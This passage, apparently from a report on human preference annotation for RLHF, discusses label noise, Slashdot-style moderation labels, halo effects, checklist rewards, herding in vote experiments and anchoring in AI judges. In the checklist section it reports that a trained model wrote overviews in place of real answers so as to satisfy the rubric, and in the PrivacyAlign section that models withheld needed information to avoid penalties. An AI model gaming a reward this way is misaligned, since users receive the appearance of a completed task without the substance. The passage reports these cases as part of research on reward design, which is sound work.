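The 58% agreement rate doesn't show who was wrong, because one would expect the same rate if the original rankings and the new participants were each right 70% of the time and made independent mistakes. The new participants, who all had at least a master's degree, may also have wanted different things from the original rankers. With only 24 participants, the result is a reason to doubt the labels but not a precise estimate of their error rate.

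The data was nevertheless good enough to train a fairly accurate reward model. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, trained Meta's Llama 3 70B as a reward model on each of four datasets. They tested the results on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. The table shows the percentage it got right:

| Training data | Raters | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
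|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Paid | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer (NVIDIA) | Paid | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |
| HelpSteer2 (NVIDIA) | Paid | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |

The volunteers' data did better overall than two of the three paid datasets, so paying raters does not guarantee better labels. The number of annotators per response may matter more than pay. HelpSteer had one, while OpenAssistant and HelpSteer2 had at least three. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and in who or what wrote the responses, so the table can't isolate the effect of either factor.

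OpenAssistant matched HelpSteer2 on ordinary chat and nearly matched it on reasoning. It did much worse on safety and on Chat-Hard, where the worse response is harder to spot. This is consistent with *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes OpenAssistant and similar datasets as substantially noisy and says that reward models trained on them struggle to separate responses of similar quality.

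A reward model can tolerate many wrong labels if the errors are random. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), researchers deliberately flipped labels in four other preference datasets, and the reward models' accuracy held up until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. This helps explain how OpenAssistant's labels could be useful in bulk even though individual labels were unreliable. The result doesn't extend to tastes that most of the volunteers shared, because errors from shared tastes aren't random.

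### The final release

OpenAssistant's successor dataset, *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, gives a fuller count of what the moderation removed. It includes data up to November 5, 2023, and has 208,584 messages and 13,854 finished trees, compared with 10,968 finished trees in the first release. About 9% of the messages (19,296) failed review or were deleted by moderators. Many of these just had the wrong language tag. The dataset also has 1,708 trees that stopped growing because their messages were low quality.

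The published files give a code for each message's author but not for its raters. For each label, they give only the average score and the number of raters. In the example that OpenAssistant prints, three raters gave a message an average quality of 0.416 on a scale from 0 to 1. They could have nearly agreed, with scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, or strongly disagreed, with scores of 0, 0.25 and 1. Outside researchers therefore can't use these files to find out which raters were unusually harsh, whether anyone's standards changed, or how many of the ratings came from the same few people. A project could avoid this by publishing each rating with an anonymous code for the rater.

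Kilcher announced the end of the project on October 24, 2023, about nine months after it began. *OpenAssistant is Completed* (Willison, 2023) reports that the team was pleased that others had used the dataset for training, but could no longer justify the effort of running the infrastructure and moderation teams.

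## Labels that record why something is good or bad

A Slashdot comment that started at 1 could reach the maximum score of 5 because four moderators found it funny, or because four moderators learned something from it. Only the moderators' labels showed which. Like the score, a preference label leaves out the reason, such as whether the chosen response was more accurate, more polite or just longer. Developers who want the reason have to ask for it, and community sites tried several ways of asking.

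### What Slashdot's labels recorded

Slashdot's moderators had ten labels. "Insightful", "Interesting", "Informative", "Funny" and "Underrated" each added a point to a comment's score, while "Offtopic", "Flamebait", "Troll", "Redundant" and "Overrated" took one away. The site's help page defines some of them fairly precisely. An "Informative" comment adds new information, while an "Insightful" one makes the reader think, perhaps with a telling counterexample. Flamebait is meant only to insult and enrage, and a troll is a subtler prank meant to provoke a response.

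The labels let readers with different tastes use the same ratings differently. For example, according to Slashdot, a reader can see more of the comments that others have rated "Insightful" by raising those comments' scores. A single score doesn't allow this because it combines all the reasons into one number.

At least one version of the site's software also discarded much of what moderators recorded. In an early-2000s release that the Linux distributor Debian has archived, each moderation overwrites the comment's stored label. Suppose three moderators call a comment "Informative" and a fourth calls it "Funny". The comment ends at "5, Funny", and a reader who takes two points off funny comments will see it at 3. A fifth moderator can't fix this by choosing "Informative", because once a comment reaches 5, further positive moderations change neither its score nor its label. The live site may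 have worked differently from the released code.

Metamoderators were supposed to overlook a mix-up between "Insightful" and "Informative", so metamoderation did little to check the distinctions that readers' personal settings relied on. The archived software stored each verdict only as a plus or minus, so an "unfair" verdict could mean either that the moderator had moved the score the wrong way or that the label was indefensible. Lampe and Resnick reported approval rates for positive and negative moderations but not for individual labels, so we can't tell from their figures whether moderators used "Informative" more accurately than "Troll".

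### Side effects of "Funny" and "Overrated"

Slashdot's "Funny" label affected a comment's author differently from its other labels. The site's FAQ explained in June 2003 that being moderated "Funny" did not help a user's karma: "You have to be smart, not just a smart-ass." An older list of tips in the same FAQ recommended jokes for earning karma, but someone had added a note that this no longer worked. The site's more recent help page again lists funny comments as a way to improve karma, so Slashdot probably dropped the rule.

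While the rule was in force, a popular joke could lower its author's karma, because negative moderations still counted. The FAQ's example of an "Overrated" comment was a knock-knock joke that had reached 5 because several moderators saw it at nearly the same time. Suppose four moderators call a joke "Funny" and two others then call it "Overrated". Its score rises from 1 to 5, then falls to 3. The joke ends two points above where it started, but its author loses karma for the two negative moderations and gains none for the four positive ones. According to the FAQ, "Overrated" was not a criticism of the author, but the FAQ's karma rules mentioned no exception for it.

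A moderator who wanted to reward a funny author could get around the rule by choosing "Insightful". If many did so, the rule would have made the labels less accurate without making jokes any rarer. Lampe and Resnick's logs cover June 2003, but they can't show whether this happened without a breakdown by label.

"Overrated" was also a weak label because it didn't describe the comment itself. A metamoderator could check whether a comment labeled "Offtopic" was off topic, but would have little to check if a moderator used "Overrated" on an opinion they disliked. Slashdot's help pages don't make clear whether metamoderators reviewed "Overrated" votes at all.

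### One label or several

A Slashdot moderator couldn't label a comment "Flamebait" and still raise its score. In an October 2000 FAQ entry, Malda declined a request to separate the label from the score change, which was meant for comments that were both flamebait and excellent. He thought such comments were too rare to justify a more complicated interface and saw too much potential for abuse.

Letting raters tick several labels would solve this problem, but unticked labels would be ambiguous. If a rater doesn't tick "inaccurate", the response might be accurate, or the rater might not have checked. Asking a yes-or-no question about each quality, as OpenAssistant did for spam, removes some of that doubt but takes longer.

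Splitting a category adds information only if raters can tell the new categories apart. Slashdot's "Insightful", "Interesting" and "Informative" overlap a good deal. If two moderators agree that a comment is good but choose among these three labels at random, they will pick the same one only a third of the time, even though they have no real disagreement. Splitting also leaves fewer ratings in each category, and nearly half of Slashdot's moderated comments had only one moderation to begin with.

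Raters have to misuse categories when there are too few of them. Slashdot had no label for plagiarism, so it told moderators in its FAQ to mark copied text "Redundant". The site later tried free-form tags, which anyone could invent and everyone could see. A user could write "!funny" for "not funny". Users could record any reason this way, but they used different words for the same thing, and Slashdot warned that it might one day change all "canine" tags to "dog". A developer could get some of the range of free-form tags and some of the consistency of a fixed list by collecting written reasons in a small pilot and building a list from the ones that come up often.

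### Separating quality from agreement

People often vote up comments they agree with, whatever the instructions say. The technology news site OSNews had built this into its rules, which defined up-votes as agreement and reserved down-votes for violations of specific rules. A comment's score was therefore its popularity minus its violations, which is hard to interpret. OSNews announced in *some changes to moderation* that it was moving violations to a separate "Report" link. The plus and minus buttons then measured only popularity and no longer counted toward anything.

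In 2022, LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI, began letting readers cast two separate votes on each comment. One is for the comment's overall value and affects its ranking and the author's karma. The other is for agreement and affects neither. Readers can vote up a well-argued comment while marking that they think it is wrong, and a comment that scores high on value but low on agreement is often worth reading.

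Preference data could use the same separation. When annotators compare two answers to a political question, a single preference label doesn't show whether they chose an answer because it was better argued or because it was closer to their own views. A developer could ask annotators separately which answer is better argued and which they agree with more, then train on the first judgment and use the second to see how far their opinions were affecting it. Asking about agreement wouldn't remove that influence, since a reader who agrees with an argument will probably also think it is better argued.

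Reasons can also keep an item with a good overall score from being accepted. Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users write and rate notes that add context to posts, asks raters to tick reasons for their verdicts. The reasons for calling a note unhelpful include incorrect information and missing or unreliable sources. If unusually many raters report the same fault, X's algorithm requires a higher overall score before it shows the note as helpful. This rule is weaker than a veto, because a note with enough support can still pass, but it keeps a widely reported error from being averaged away.

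### How weights decide the winner

A site or developer that keeps its labels separate must still decide how much each label counts. IPVM, a trade publication about video surveillance, pays members for the votes their comments receive. *Informative Votes Now Count 2x* (Honovich, 2019) explains that every "agree", "informative" or "funny" vote had been worth $0.35 until the site doubled the value of "informative" votes. A member with 51 "informative" votes would now rank above one with 100 "agree" votes, by 102 to 100, even though no comments or votes had changed.

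The same thing can happen to AI responses. Some preference datasets ask annotators to score each response on several attributes. NVIDIA's HelpSteer, for example, uses helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Suppose annotators rate two responses from 1 to 5 on just accuracy and tone. Response A gets 5 for accuracy and 2 for tone, and response B gets 3 for accuracy and 5 for tone.

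| Weight on accuracy | Weight on tone | Response A | Response B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3.50 | 4.00 | B |
| 60% | 40% | 3.80 | 3.80 | Tie |
| 75% | 25% | 4.25 | 3.50 | A |

An annotator who gives only an overall preference applies weights like these privately. If half the annotators weight accuracy at 50% and half at 75%, their votes split evenly and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the two responses equal scores. Annotators who couldn't tell the responses apart would produce the same result. Attribute ratings would show that these annotators agree about both responses and disagree only about how much each attribute matters. The developer could also change the weights for a medical product without collecting new ratings.

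A weighted average lets a high score on one attribute offset a low score on another, but some low scores should disqualify a response. If response B scored 3 for accuracy because it gave a dangerous dose of a drug, no score for tone should make up for that. A developer can handle such cases by setting a minimum accuracy score that a response must reach before its other scores count.

### The halo effect

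Separate ratings are useful only if raters judge each attribute separately, and often they don't. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were too closely related to be independent judgments. The officers' general impression of each man seemed to influence all his ratings, which Thorndike called the halo effect.

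Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson tested this in 1977. Students watched one of two interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke with a foreign accent. Those who saw him behave warmly tended to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw him behave coldly tended to find them irritating.

Slashdot's users suspected something similar. The site's FAQ included a complaint that early comments collected points for seeming informative because their authors sounded confident. Malda answered that moderators should check any links and perhaps skip comments whose facts they couldn't judge. That is good advice for annotators too, but they can follow it fully only if the interface lets them skip items.

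The halo effect also changes how much each quality counts toward the overall score. Suppose each extra point for tone raises a rater's accuracy score by 0.3 points, and the developer weights accuracy at 60% and tone at 40%. A one-point improvement in tone then adds 0.58 to the overall score: 0.40 directly and 0.18 through the accuracy rating. A real one-point improvement in accuracy adds 0.60. The developer meant accuracy to count 1.5 times as much as tone, but the two count almost equally.

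Ratings of different attributes can be highly correlated without a halo effect, because a careful writer may produce answers that are both accurate and polite. A developer could test for the effect by changing one attribute and keeping the others the same. For example, they could rewrite some responses in a more confident tone without changing any facts, then give the two versions to different annotators. If the more confident versions get higher accuracy ratings, tone is affecting those ratings. Having different people rate each attribute would also help, though each would still see the whole response.

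### Checklists in place of fixed attributes

Fixed attributes such as "coherence" fit some requests badly, because a translation can be coherent and still be incorrect. In 2025 and 2026, researchers increasingly trained models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular request, and usually had another AI model apply them.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), from a project at Apple, tested one version of these labels. A large model wrote a list of yes-or-no questions for each of 130,000 user requests and gave each question a weight from 0 to 100. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the questions were whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was an accurate and complete translation. An AI judge then scored two responses on every question, with help from a small program when code could check the answer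 exactly. The response with the higher weighted average was treated as the preferred one when training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The researchers compared this with several other ways of choosing the preferred response. IFEval and InFoBench test whether a model follows explicit instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare its general answers with those of another model. Higher scores are better on all four:

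| Source of feedback | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| AI judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| AI judge, four fixed attributes averaged | 74.6 | 80.0 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| AI judge, checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The most informative comparison is between the checklist and the single overall score, because both used the same judge and nearly the same prompt. The checklist improved the model on all four tests, and the overall score made it worse on all four. One example suggests why. The judge gave an overall score of 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and a garbled mixture of languages. With the checklist, it gave the translation 95.2 and the mixture 0.

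The title claims more than the table supports, because the Skywork reward model did better on both general tests and far better on AlpacaEval. The checklist did better on following explicit instructions, which is what a checklist most directly measures. Checklists identified the safer response on RewardBench 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork.

With checklists that a model wrote from the request alone, the IFEval score was 76.9, slightly below the starting model's. Better checklists came from generating responses of varying quality and then listing the ways they could fail. People who write rubrics for annotators could likewise start from real mistakes instead of a general idea of quality.

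Even good questions can miss a bad response. In early experiments, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself, presumably because an overview satisfied many of the questions. The researchers then added a question to every list about whether the response directly addressed the request. They also defined an acceptable response as one that satisfies every item, but scored responses with a weighted average. A fluent Spanish sentence with the wrong meaning would fail one of the two translation questions and still get about half marks.

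### Rare labels and written reasons

Annotators may agree well about one attribute and poorly about another. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on messages that AI agents had written on a user's behalf. For each pair of messages, annotators marked whether each one leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something the task needed. They also chose the better message and explained their judgment in writing.

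| Judgment | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which message is better | 78.1% | 0.606 |
| Leaks sensitive information | 78.4% | 0.558 |
| Omits needed information | 75.8% | 0.120 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The three raw figures are similar, but annotators marked only 16.5% of messages as omitting something. Two people who marked messages at random at that rate would agree 72% of the time, mostly because both would usually leave a message unmarked.

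Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa largely to this rarity. That explains why the raw agreement is high, but it doesn't make the individual labels reliable. Going by their figures, when one annotator marked an omission, a second annotator also marked it only about 27% of the time, compared with about 81% for leaks. Annotators probably disagreed about omissions because they saw the two messages but not the emails, calendar entries and other records the agent had used, so they could notice a missing detail mainly when the other message included it.

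The researchers considered the omission labels too sparse to train on, so they trained a reward model on the overall preferences and the leak labels only. They also tried an untrained AI judge that could read all of the annotations for the same request, including the omission labels and the written reasons. The table shows the percentage of messages with each fault after training:

| Model | Feedback | Leaks | Omits | Neither |
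|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | None | 56.1 | 53.4 | 19.1 |
| | Reward model | 27.8 | 62.4 | 26.1 |
| | Judge with annotations | 28.6 | 51.2 | 32.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 63.0 | 49.4 | 18.9 |
| | Reward model | 35.1 | 60.1 | 25.8 |
| | Judge with annotations | 40.8 | 51.9 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 74.6 | 41.2 | 13.3 |
| | Reward model | 46.8 | 59.3 | 18.4 |
| | Judge with annotations | 41.2 | 48.8 | 28.1 |

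With the reward model, every language model leaked less and omitted more. Leaving out a noisy label kept its noise out of the reward model but also left little to discourage omissions. The overall preferences should have discouraged unhelpful messages, and the Nemotron reward model predicted those preferences correctly on 83% of new pairs, but the language model still avoided leaks by withholding useful information.

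The judge that read the annotations did better overall with all three models, although omissions still rose somewhat with both Qwen models. The written reasons may not explain the improvement, because the judge also had the omission labels and had annotations for the exact request it was scoring. In a smaller test with the same limitation, AI judges agreed more with the researchers' own labels on 30 pairs when the judges could read annotators' labels and comments on the other message in the pair. Average kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.54 for leaks and from 0.29 to 0.37 for omissions.

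Combining several annotators' verdicts also made the omission labels more useful. The majority verdict agreed with the researchers' omission labels at a kappa of 0.39, far above the 0.12 between individual annotators, so the noisy labels contained some information. A developer could therefore collect more votes on a rare but important fault instead of dropping its label. Showing annotators the agent's source records might help more, since extra votes can't reveal an omission that no annotator can see.

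## Herding when raters can see earlier judgments

Combining several verdicts reduces errors only to the extent that raters reach them independently. On many community sites, raters can see an item's current score before they vote and may shift their votes toward it, which researchers call herding. Even raters who only want to be right can have good reason to copy earlier voters, and their votes then increase the count without adding new evidence.

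### How copying becomes reasonable

Economists call the extreme case an information cascade, in which people make the same choice whatever their own evidence suggests. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains it with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, who decide in turn, each seeing the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. Suppose they are voting on a comment that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person's own impression is right 70% of the time.

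1. Ann has only her own impression to go on. If it is favorable she votes up, so the others can tell what she thought.
2. Bob sees Ann's up-vote. If his impression is favorable too, he votes up. If it is unfavorable, the two impressions cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Carol sees two up-votes. Ann's impression must have been favorable and Bob's probably was. Even if Carol's own impression is unfavorable, the chance that the comment is good is still about 57%, so she votes up.
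4. Later voters know that Carol would have voted up regardless, so her vote tells them nothing. They are in the same position she was, and they vote up too.

If Ann and Bob vote differently, their votes cancel out and Carol decides as though she were first. But a cascade usually starts soon. In this example, the chance that one has started is 79% after two votes and 96% after four.

The cascade can also go the wrong way. If each person's impression is right with probability $p$, then

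$$P(\text{correct cascade}) = \frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

When $p$ is 70%, the cascade is correct about 75% of the time. A majority vote of three people who judged separately would be right 78% of the time, so three independent raters do better than a thousand who can see earlier votes.

A trusted first voter makes herding worse. If everyone knows that Ann is slightly more accurate than the rest, Bob follows her even when he disagrees, as do the others, so the group's verdict is just Ann's. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges on the ancient Jewish high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from deferring to the senior ones.

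Cascades are also fragile because they rest on the evidence of only a few people, so one new piece of public evidence can end one. If people could see each other's evidence instead of only the votes, a large group would almost certainly settle on the right answer.

Real raters can abstain, and they don't calculate probabilities like this. A cascade may never form if raters have enough options to express fine degrees of opinion, because each judgment then usually reveals some of the evidence behind it. An up-or-down vote or a choice between response A and response B hides most of that evidence.

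### The music-market experiment

If early votes carry so much weight, popularity should depend partly on luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by repeating the same process in separate groups. On their website, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers split the rest at random into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Download counts in every world started at zero.

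In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among participants who saw no download counts. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

Someone who saw only one of these worlds would have found a clear consensus about which songs were best. The researchers could see the role of luck only by comparing worlds, which a real site can't do because it has just one history.

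Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs by popularity instead of in random order. Part of the increase could have come from position, since people may try whatever is at the top.

In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) inverted the true popularity ranking of songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But Watts said in a news report republished by Observatório da Imprensa that songs sometimes recovered their real ranking because listeners noticed they were better or worse than their listed rank.

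### The 2013 vote experiment

The music market was artificial, and taste in music has no right answer. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested herding on a real, unnamed news site where users submitted links to articles and voted each other's comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments a false up-vote, a false down-vote or nothing. According to Observatório da Imprensa, 4,049 comments got a false up-vote and 1,942 got a false down-vote, which left about 95,000 for comparison. Because the assignment was random, the comments in each group should have been equally good on average.

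A false up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up, so a 5% chance of an up-vote would become 6.6%. The chance of a down-vote did not change, so viewers were not correcting the false up-votes. After five months, these comments had ratings 25% higher on average. The site's mean rating was 1.9, so the average gain was about half a point, but some comments gained far more. *The Problem With Online Ratings*, Aral's article in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that comments with a false up-vote were 30% more likely than the others to reach a score of at least 10.

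False down-votes made viewers more likely to vote the comment down, but even more likely to vote it up, and the final ratings were indistinguishable from those of untouched comments. Users could mark each other as friends or enemies. An author's friends were quick to offset a false down-vote by voting the comment up, but enemies did not offset false up-votes.

MIT News reports that up-votes led to herding on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about economics, IT, "fun" or general news. It's hard to see why business and economics would differ. With only 4,049 up-voted comments spread across these topics, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in some of them.

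Both kinds of false vote also led more people to vote. Most votes on the site were positive, so extra turnout would raise scores even if nobody changed their mind. Taylor's *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* explains how the researchers checked this by following the same users over time. They found little evidence that a false vote attracted a different kind of voter, but users did change how often they voted up. Changed opinions were therefore at least part of the effect. This part matters most for paid annotators, who must label every item they are given and so can't produce a turnout effect.

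### Different results on Reddit

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. Their program gave about a third of each an up-vote and about a third a down-vote, then recorded the scores four days later and subtracted its own vote. The results differed from the earlier ones, especially for down-votes:

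| Items | Mean rating after a false up-vote | Mean rating after a false down-vote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the 2013 news site | +25% | No significant change |
| Reddit posts | +11% | −5% |
| Reddit comments | No significant change | −37% |

The 2013 site listed comments by time, so a false vote changed the score that readers saw but not the comment's place on the page. Reddit sorts by votes and by default shows only the top 200 comments in a discussion, so a single down-vote could push a comment out of view, where readers couldn't correct its score. Glenski and Weninger think that greater visibility explains most of what posts gained from an up-vote.

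Averages are also unreliable on Reddit because a few hugely popular items dominate them. Tests that compared the whole range of scores did find a difference for up-voted comments, so concluding that the votes had no effect would be too strong. The 2013 experiment is better evidence of how an earlier vote influences a rater's judgment, and the Reddit experiment of what one vote does on a site that sorts by votes.

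Raters also seem to care whose judgment they see. *Do I Follow My Friends or the Crowd?* found that users always herded toward their friends' movie ratings, but moved either toward or away from strangers' ratings, depending on how popular the movie was. *What Drives Herding Behavior in Online Ratings?* (Sunder, Kim and Yorkston, 2019) found that experienced raters discounted the crowd but still followed their friends. If annotators behave the same way, experience won't fully prevent herding on a team whose members can see which colleague gave each label.

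In 2013 Reddit began letting forum moderators hide the scores of new comments for a set time. Readers can still learn something about earlier votes if the site keeps using them to sort comments.

### Public votes as preference labels

Public votes are a cheap source of preference data because users have already cast them. The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP) contains about 385,000 preference labels derived from Reddit votes and meant for training reward models. Each record has a question from one of 18 forums, on topics such as cooking or legal advice, and two comments that answer it.

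Comments that appear early have more time to collect votes, so SHP doesn't just treat the higher-scoring comment as the better one. Suppose someone posts comment B at 9:00 and someone else posts comment A at noon. If A ends up with the higher score, it won despite having less time, and SHP records it as preferred. If B ends up higher, its three-hour head start could be the reason, and SHP leaves the pair out. (One line on the dataset's page states this rule backwards, but the explanation and the data fields agree on this version.)

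The rule deals with the head start but not with herding. If a comment gets a few lucky up-votes early, later readers see a higher score and Reddit moves the comment up the page. According to the dataset's page, the labels might have been different if users had voted without seeing the scores. In the page's example (easier to read in Stanford NLP's copy on DagsHub), someone asks how to take raspberries apart. The preferred comment appeared two seconds after the other and scored 340 points to the other's 166. The two-second difference can't explain the gap in scores, but early luck could explain some of it, and the gap doesn't represent hundreds of independent judgments.

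The dataset's page suggests that developers may get better results from pairs in which one comment has at least twice the other's score, because the signal is stronger. This makes sense if votes are independent, but herding also widens gaps, as the music market showed, so early votes may have mattered most in some of the most lopsided pairs. The page reports that this filtering improved accuracy on most test pairs, but the test labels came from the same kind of votes.

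Random variation in early votes would mostly average out across discussions. But if early voters tend to prefer short, confident answers, herding would amplify that preference throughout the labels.

The posting-time rule could also add its own bias, because the preferred comment is always the later one. Suppose the later comment is longer in 60 of 100 pairs, and readers don't care about length. The later comment scores higher in half of the pairs, and SHP keeps those 50. The preferred comment is longer in 30 of them, or 60%, so a reward model would learn that people like longer answers. A developer could test for this by showing new raters a random sample of pairs, including ones the rule excluded, without the scores or posting times.

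Developers also use public votes to test models. *HumanRankEval* (Gritta, Lampouras and Iacobacci, 2024) uses 28,000 answers to 7,000 questions from Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange, where users vote on answers. It scores a language model by whether the model assigns higher probability to the higher-voted answers. Its filters require a minimum number of votes but don't account for when people posted the answers. On average, each answer has about twice as many votes as the next one down, which could reflect quality, earlier posting or herding. The votes contain some information about quality, since the resulting ranking of models correlated at 0.96 with one based on people's direct comparisons of model answers. But a ranking that averages over 7,000 questions can be accurate even if many individual labels are wrong.

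### Showing annotators an AI suggestion

Annotators don't usually see a public score, but many projects show them something similar. To save time, a project may have an AI model propose a label for a person to check. People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, a tendency psychologists call anchoring.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the effect of seeing suggested labels in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The annotators read excerpts from community conversations, in New York about COVID-19 vaccination and in Boston about local problems, and marked which themes came up. One group worked without suggestions. Others saw a list headed "Suggested tags" or "Suggested tags from AI", or saw the AI's choices already highlighted on the form. Five people labeled each excerpt in each version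 of the task.

Annotators who saw suggestions adopted them often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. They also reported more confidence in their work but were no faster. On the New York excerpts, annotators averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. The assisted groups probably spent some of the extra time answering an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were.

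The project's quality checks did not detect the change. Each annotator answered two test questions, and the failure rate was about the same with and without suggestions. The researchers had chosen questions that nearly everyone answered the same way (14 of 15 people, in one case). Anchoring should matter most on ambiguous items, where a wrong suggestion still looks plausible.

It's unclear whether the assisted labels were worse, because the task was subjective and the AI may have pointed out themes that people had missed. But they were no longer a fair test of the AI, whose measured performance rose significantly when the researchers scored it against them. Suppose an AI judge agrees with people 70% of the time when they work alone. If people accept its suggestion without thinking on a third of items, agreement rises to 80%, although neither the judge nor the people have become more accurate.

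The same arithmetic applies when a second annotator sees the first one's label before judging it, as Slashdot's metamoderators did. Replacing the second annotator with a model may not help, since *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that model raters are also less independent when they see prior scores.

### The order of the responses

Even when raters can't see earlier judgments, the order in which they see the responses may affect their ratings. Researchers have measured this effect mostly in AI judges, and its direction varies. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), a model's choices matched people's 63.0% of the time when the response that people preferred came first and 69.3% when it came second, so the model favored the second response. Other studies have more often found that judges favor the first.

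*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared three AI judges with people on pairs of responses in random order. All three judges favored the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time, while people's choices were split almost exactly evenly. If the researchers shuffled the pairs after people had judged them, people's choices would have split evenly even if order had influenced them, so the result doesn't show that people are immune to order.

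Another test is to show a judge the same pair in both orders. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) did this with 1,200 pairs and four AI judges that had to pick a winner. A judge contradicted itself if it picked the same position both times, and the rate ranged from 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Some of these contradictions may be due to chance, since a judge that picked at random would contradict itself on half of the pairs. A developer can check for a position preference by seeing whether the contradictions mostly favor one position.

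Response order distorts results most when it is correlated with something the developer wants to measure. Suppose two models are equally good, raters pick the second response 60% of the time, and the new model's answer always comes second. The new model wins 60% of comparisons, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a score advantage of about 0.4. Randomizing the order brings the new model's expected win rate back to 50%. Raters still make the same mistakes on individual pairs, but the mistakes no longer favor either model.

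### Judging alone before discussing

Hiding annotators' judgments from each other can keep them from correcting each other's mistakes. If one of three annotators notices that a response gives a false date and the other two miss it, a blind majority vote discards the correct judgment. In a discussion, the annotator who noticed can point to the date. Voters in a cascade can't share their evidence this way. But discussion also reveals who thinks what, and a confident or senior person who speaks first could start the copying that blind judgment prevents.

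In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) describes a similar problem with AI suggestions, which can anchor the experts who see them. Hiding the suggestions removes the anchoring but leaves the experts without any help. Dietz proposes that people decide what information a good answer must contain, and that the AI only check whether each answer contains it. People then make the important decision before there is an AI verdict to copy.

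A simpler solution is to have annotators record their own judgments before comparing them. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) used this method to test several automatic ways of grading AI agents. Two annotators separately answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 120 episodes in which an agent carried out a task. They disagreed on 80 of the 360 answers, then settled those together.

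Because the researchers had kept the original answers, they could repeat their comparison of the grading methods on just the 280 that the annotators had agreed on from the start. This check would have been impossible if the annotators had worked together from the beginning. The main differences between methods remained for two of the questions. For the third, the order of the methods changed and the results were too uncertain to separate them, so the paper makes no claim about which was best.

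Dropping the disputed answers also removes many of the hardest cases, so the check can't show whether the annotators settled them correctly. A project could test this by asking an outside expert to judge a sample of the answers that changed, without saying which version came first. It could test the effect of AI suggestions the same way, by showing them only after annotators have committed to an answer and then checking whether the revisions were improvements.

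## Combining the ratings of people who disagree

Annotators who judge separately often disagree, and the developer then has to combine their judgments into one training signal. Suppose seven of ten annotators say a chatbot's answer is not offensive and three say it is. How the developer should treat the three dissenting judgments depends on why the developer asked ten people.

### What an annotator's judgment is for

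In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In one, they extend the developer's judgment to cases its staff have no time to consider. If the staff would have said "no", the three annotators made an error, and the developer has no reason to defer to them.

Annotators may instead supply evidence about something the developer doesn't know. If three in ten rate an answer as offensive, the developer should take seriously the possibility that it is, even if the staff disagree. Sometimes the developer doesn't know what the community thinks, and then the fact that 30% found the answer offensive is part of the finding.

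Annotators may instead have authority to settle the question because they represent the public, as a sort of "mini-legislature". In that case, the three were outvoted, but nobody made a mistake. Coyne argues that annotators have this authority only if the developer selects them randomly or representatively and agrees to be bound by their decisions.

| What annotators do | The three "yes" answers | Whom to recruit | What to train on |
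|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgment | Errors, if the staff disagree | People who judge as the staff would | Usually the majority answer |
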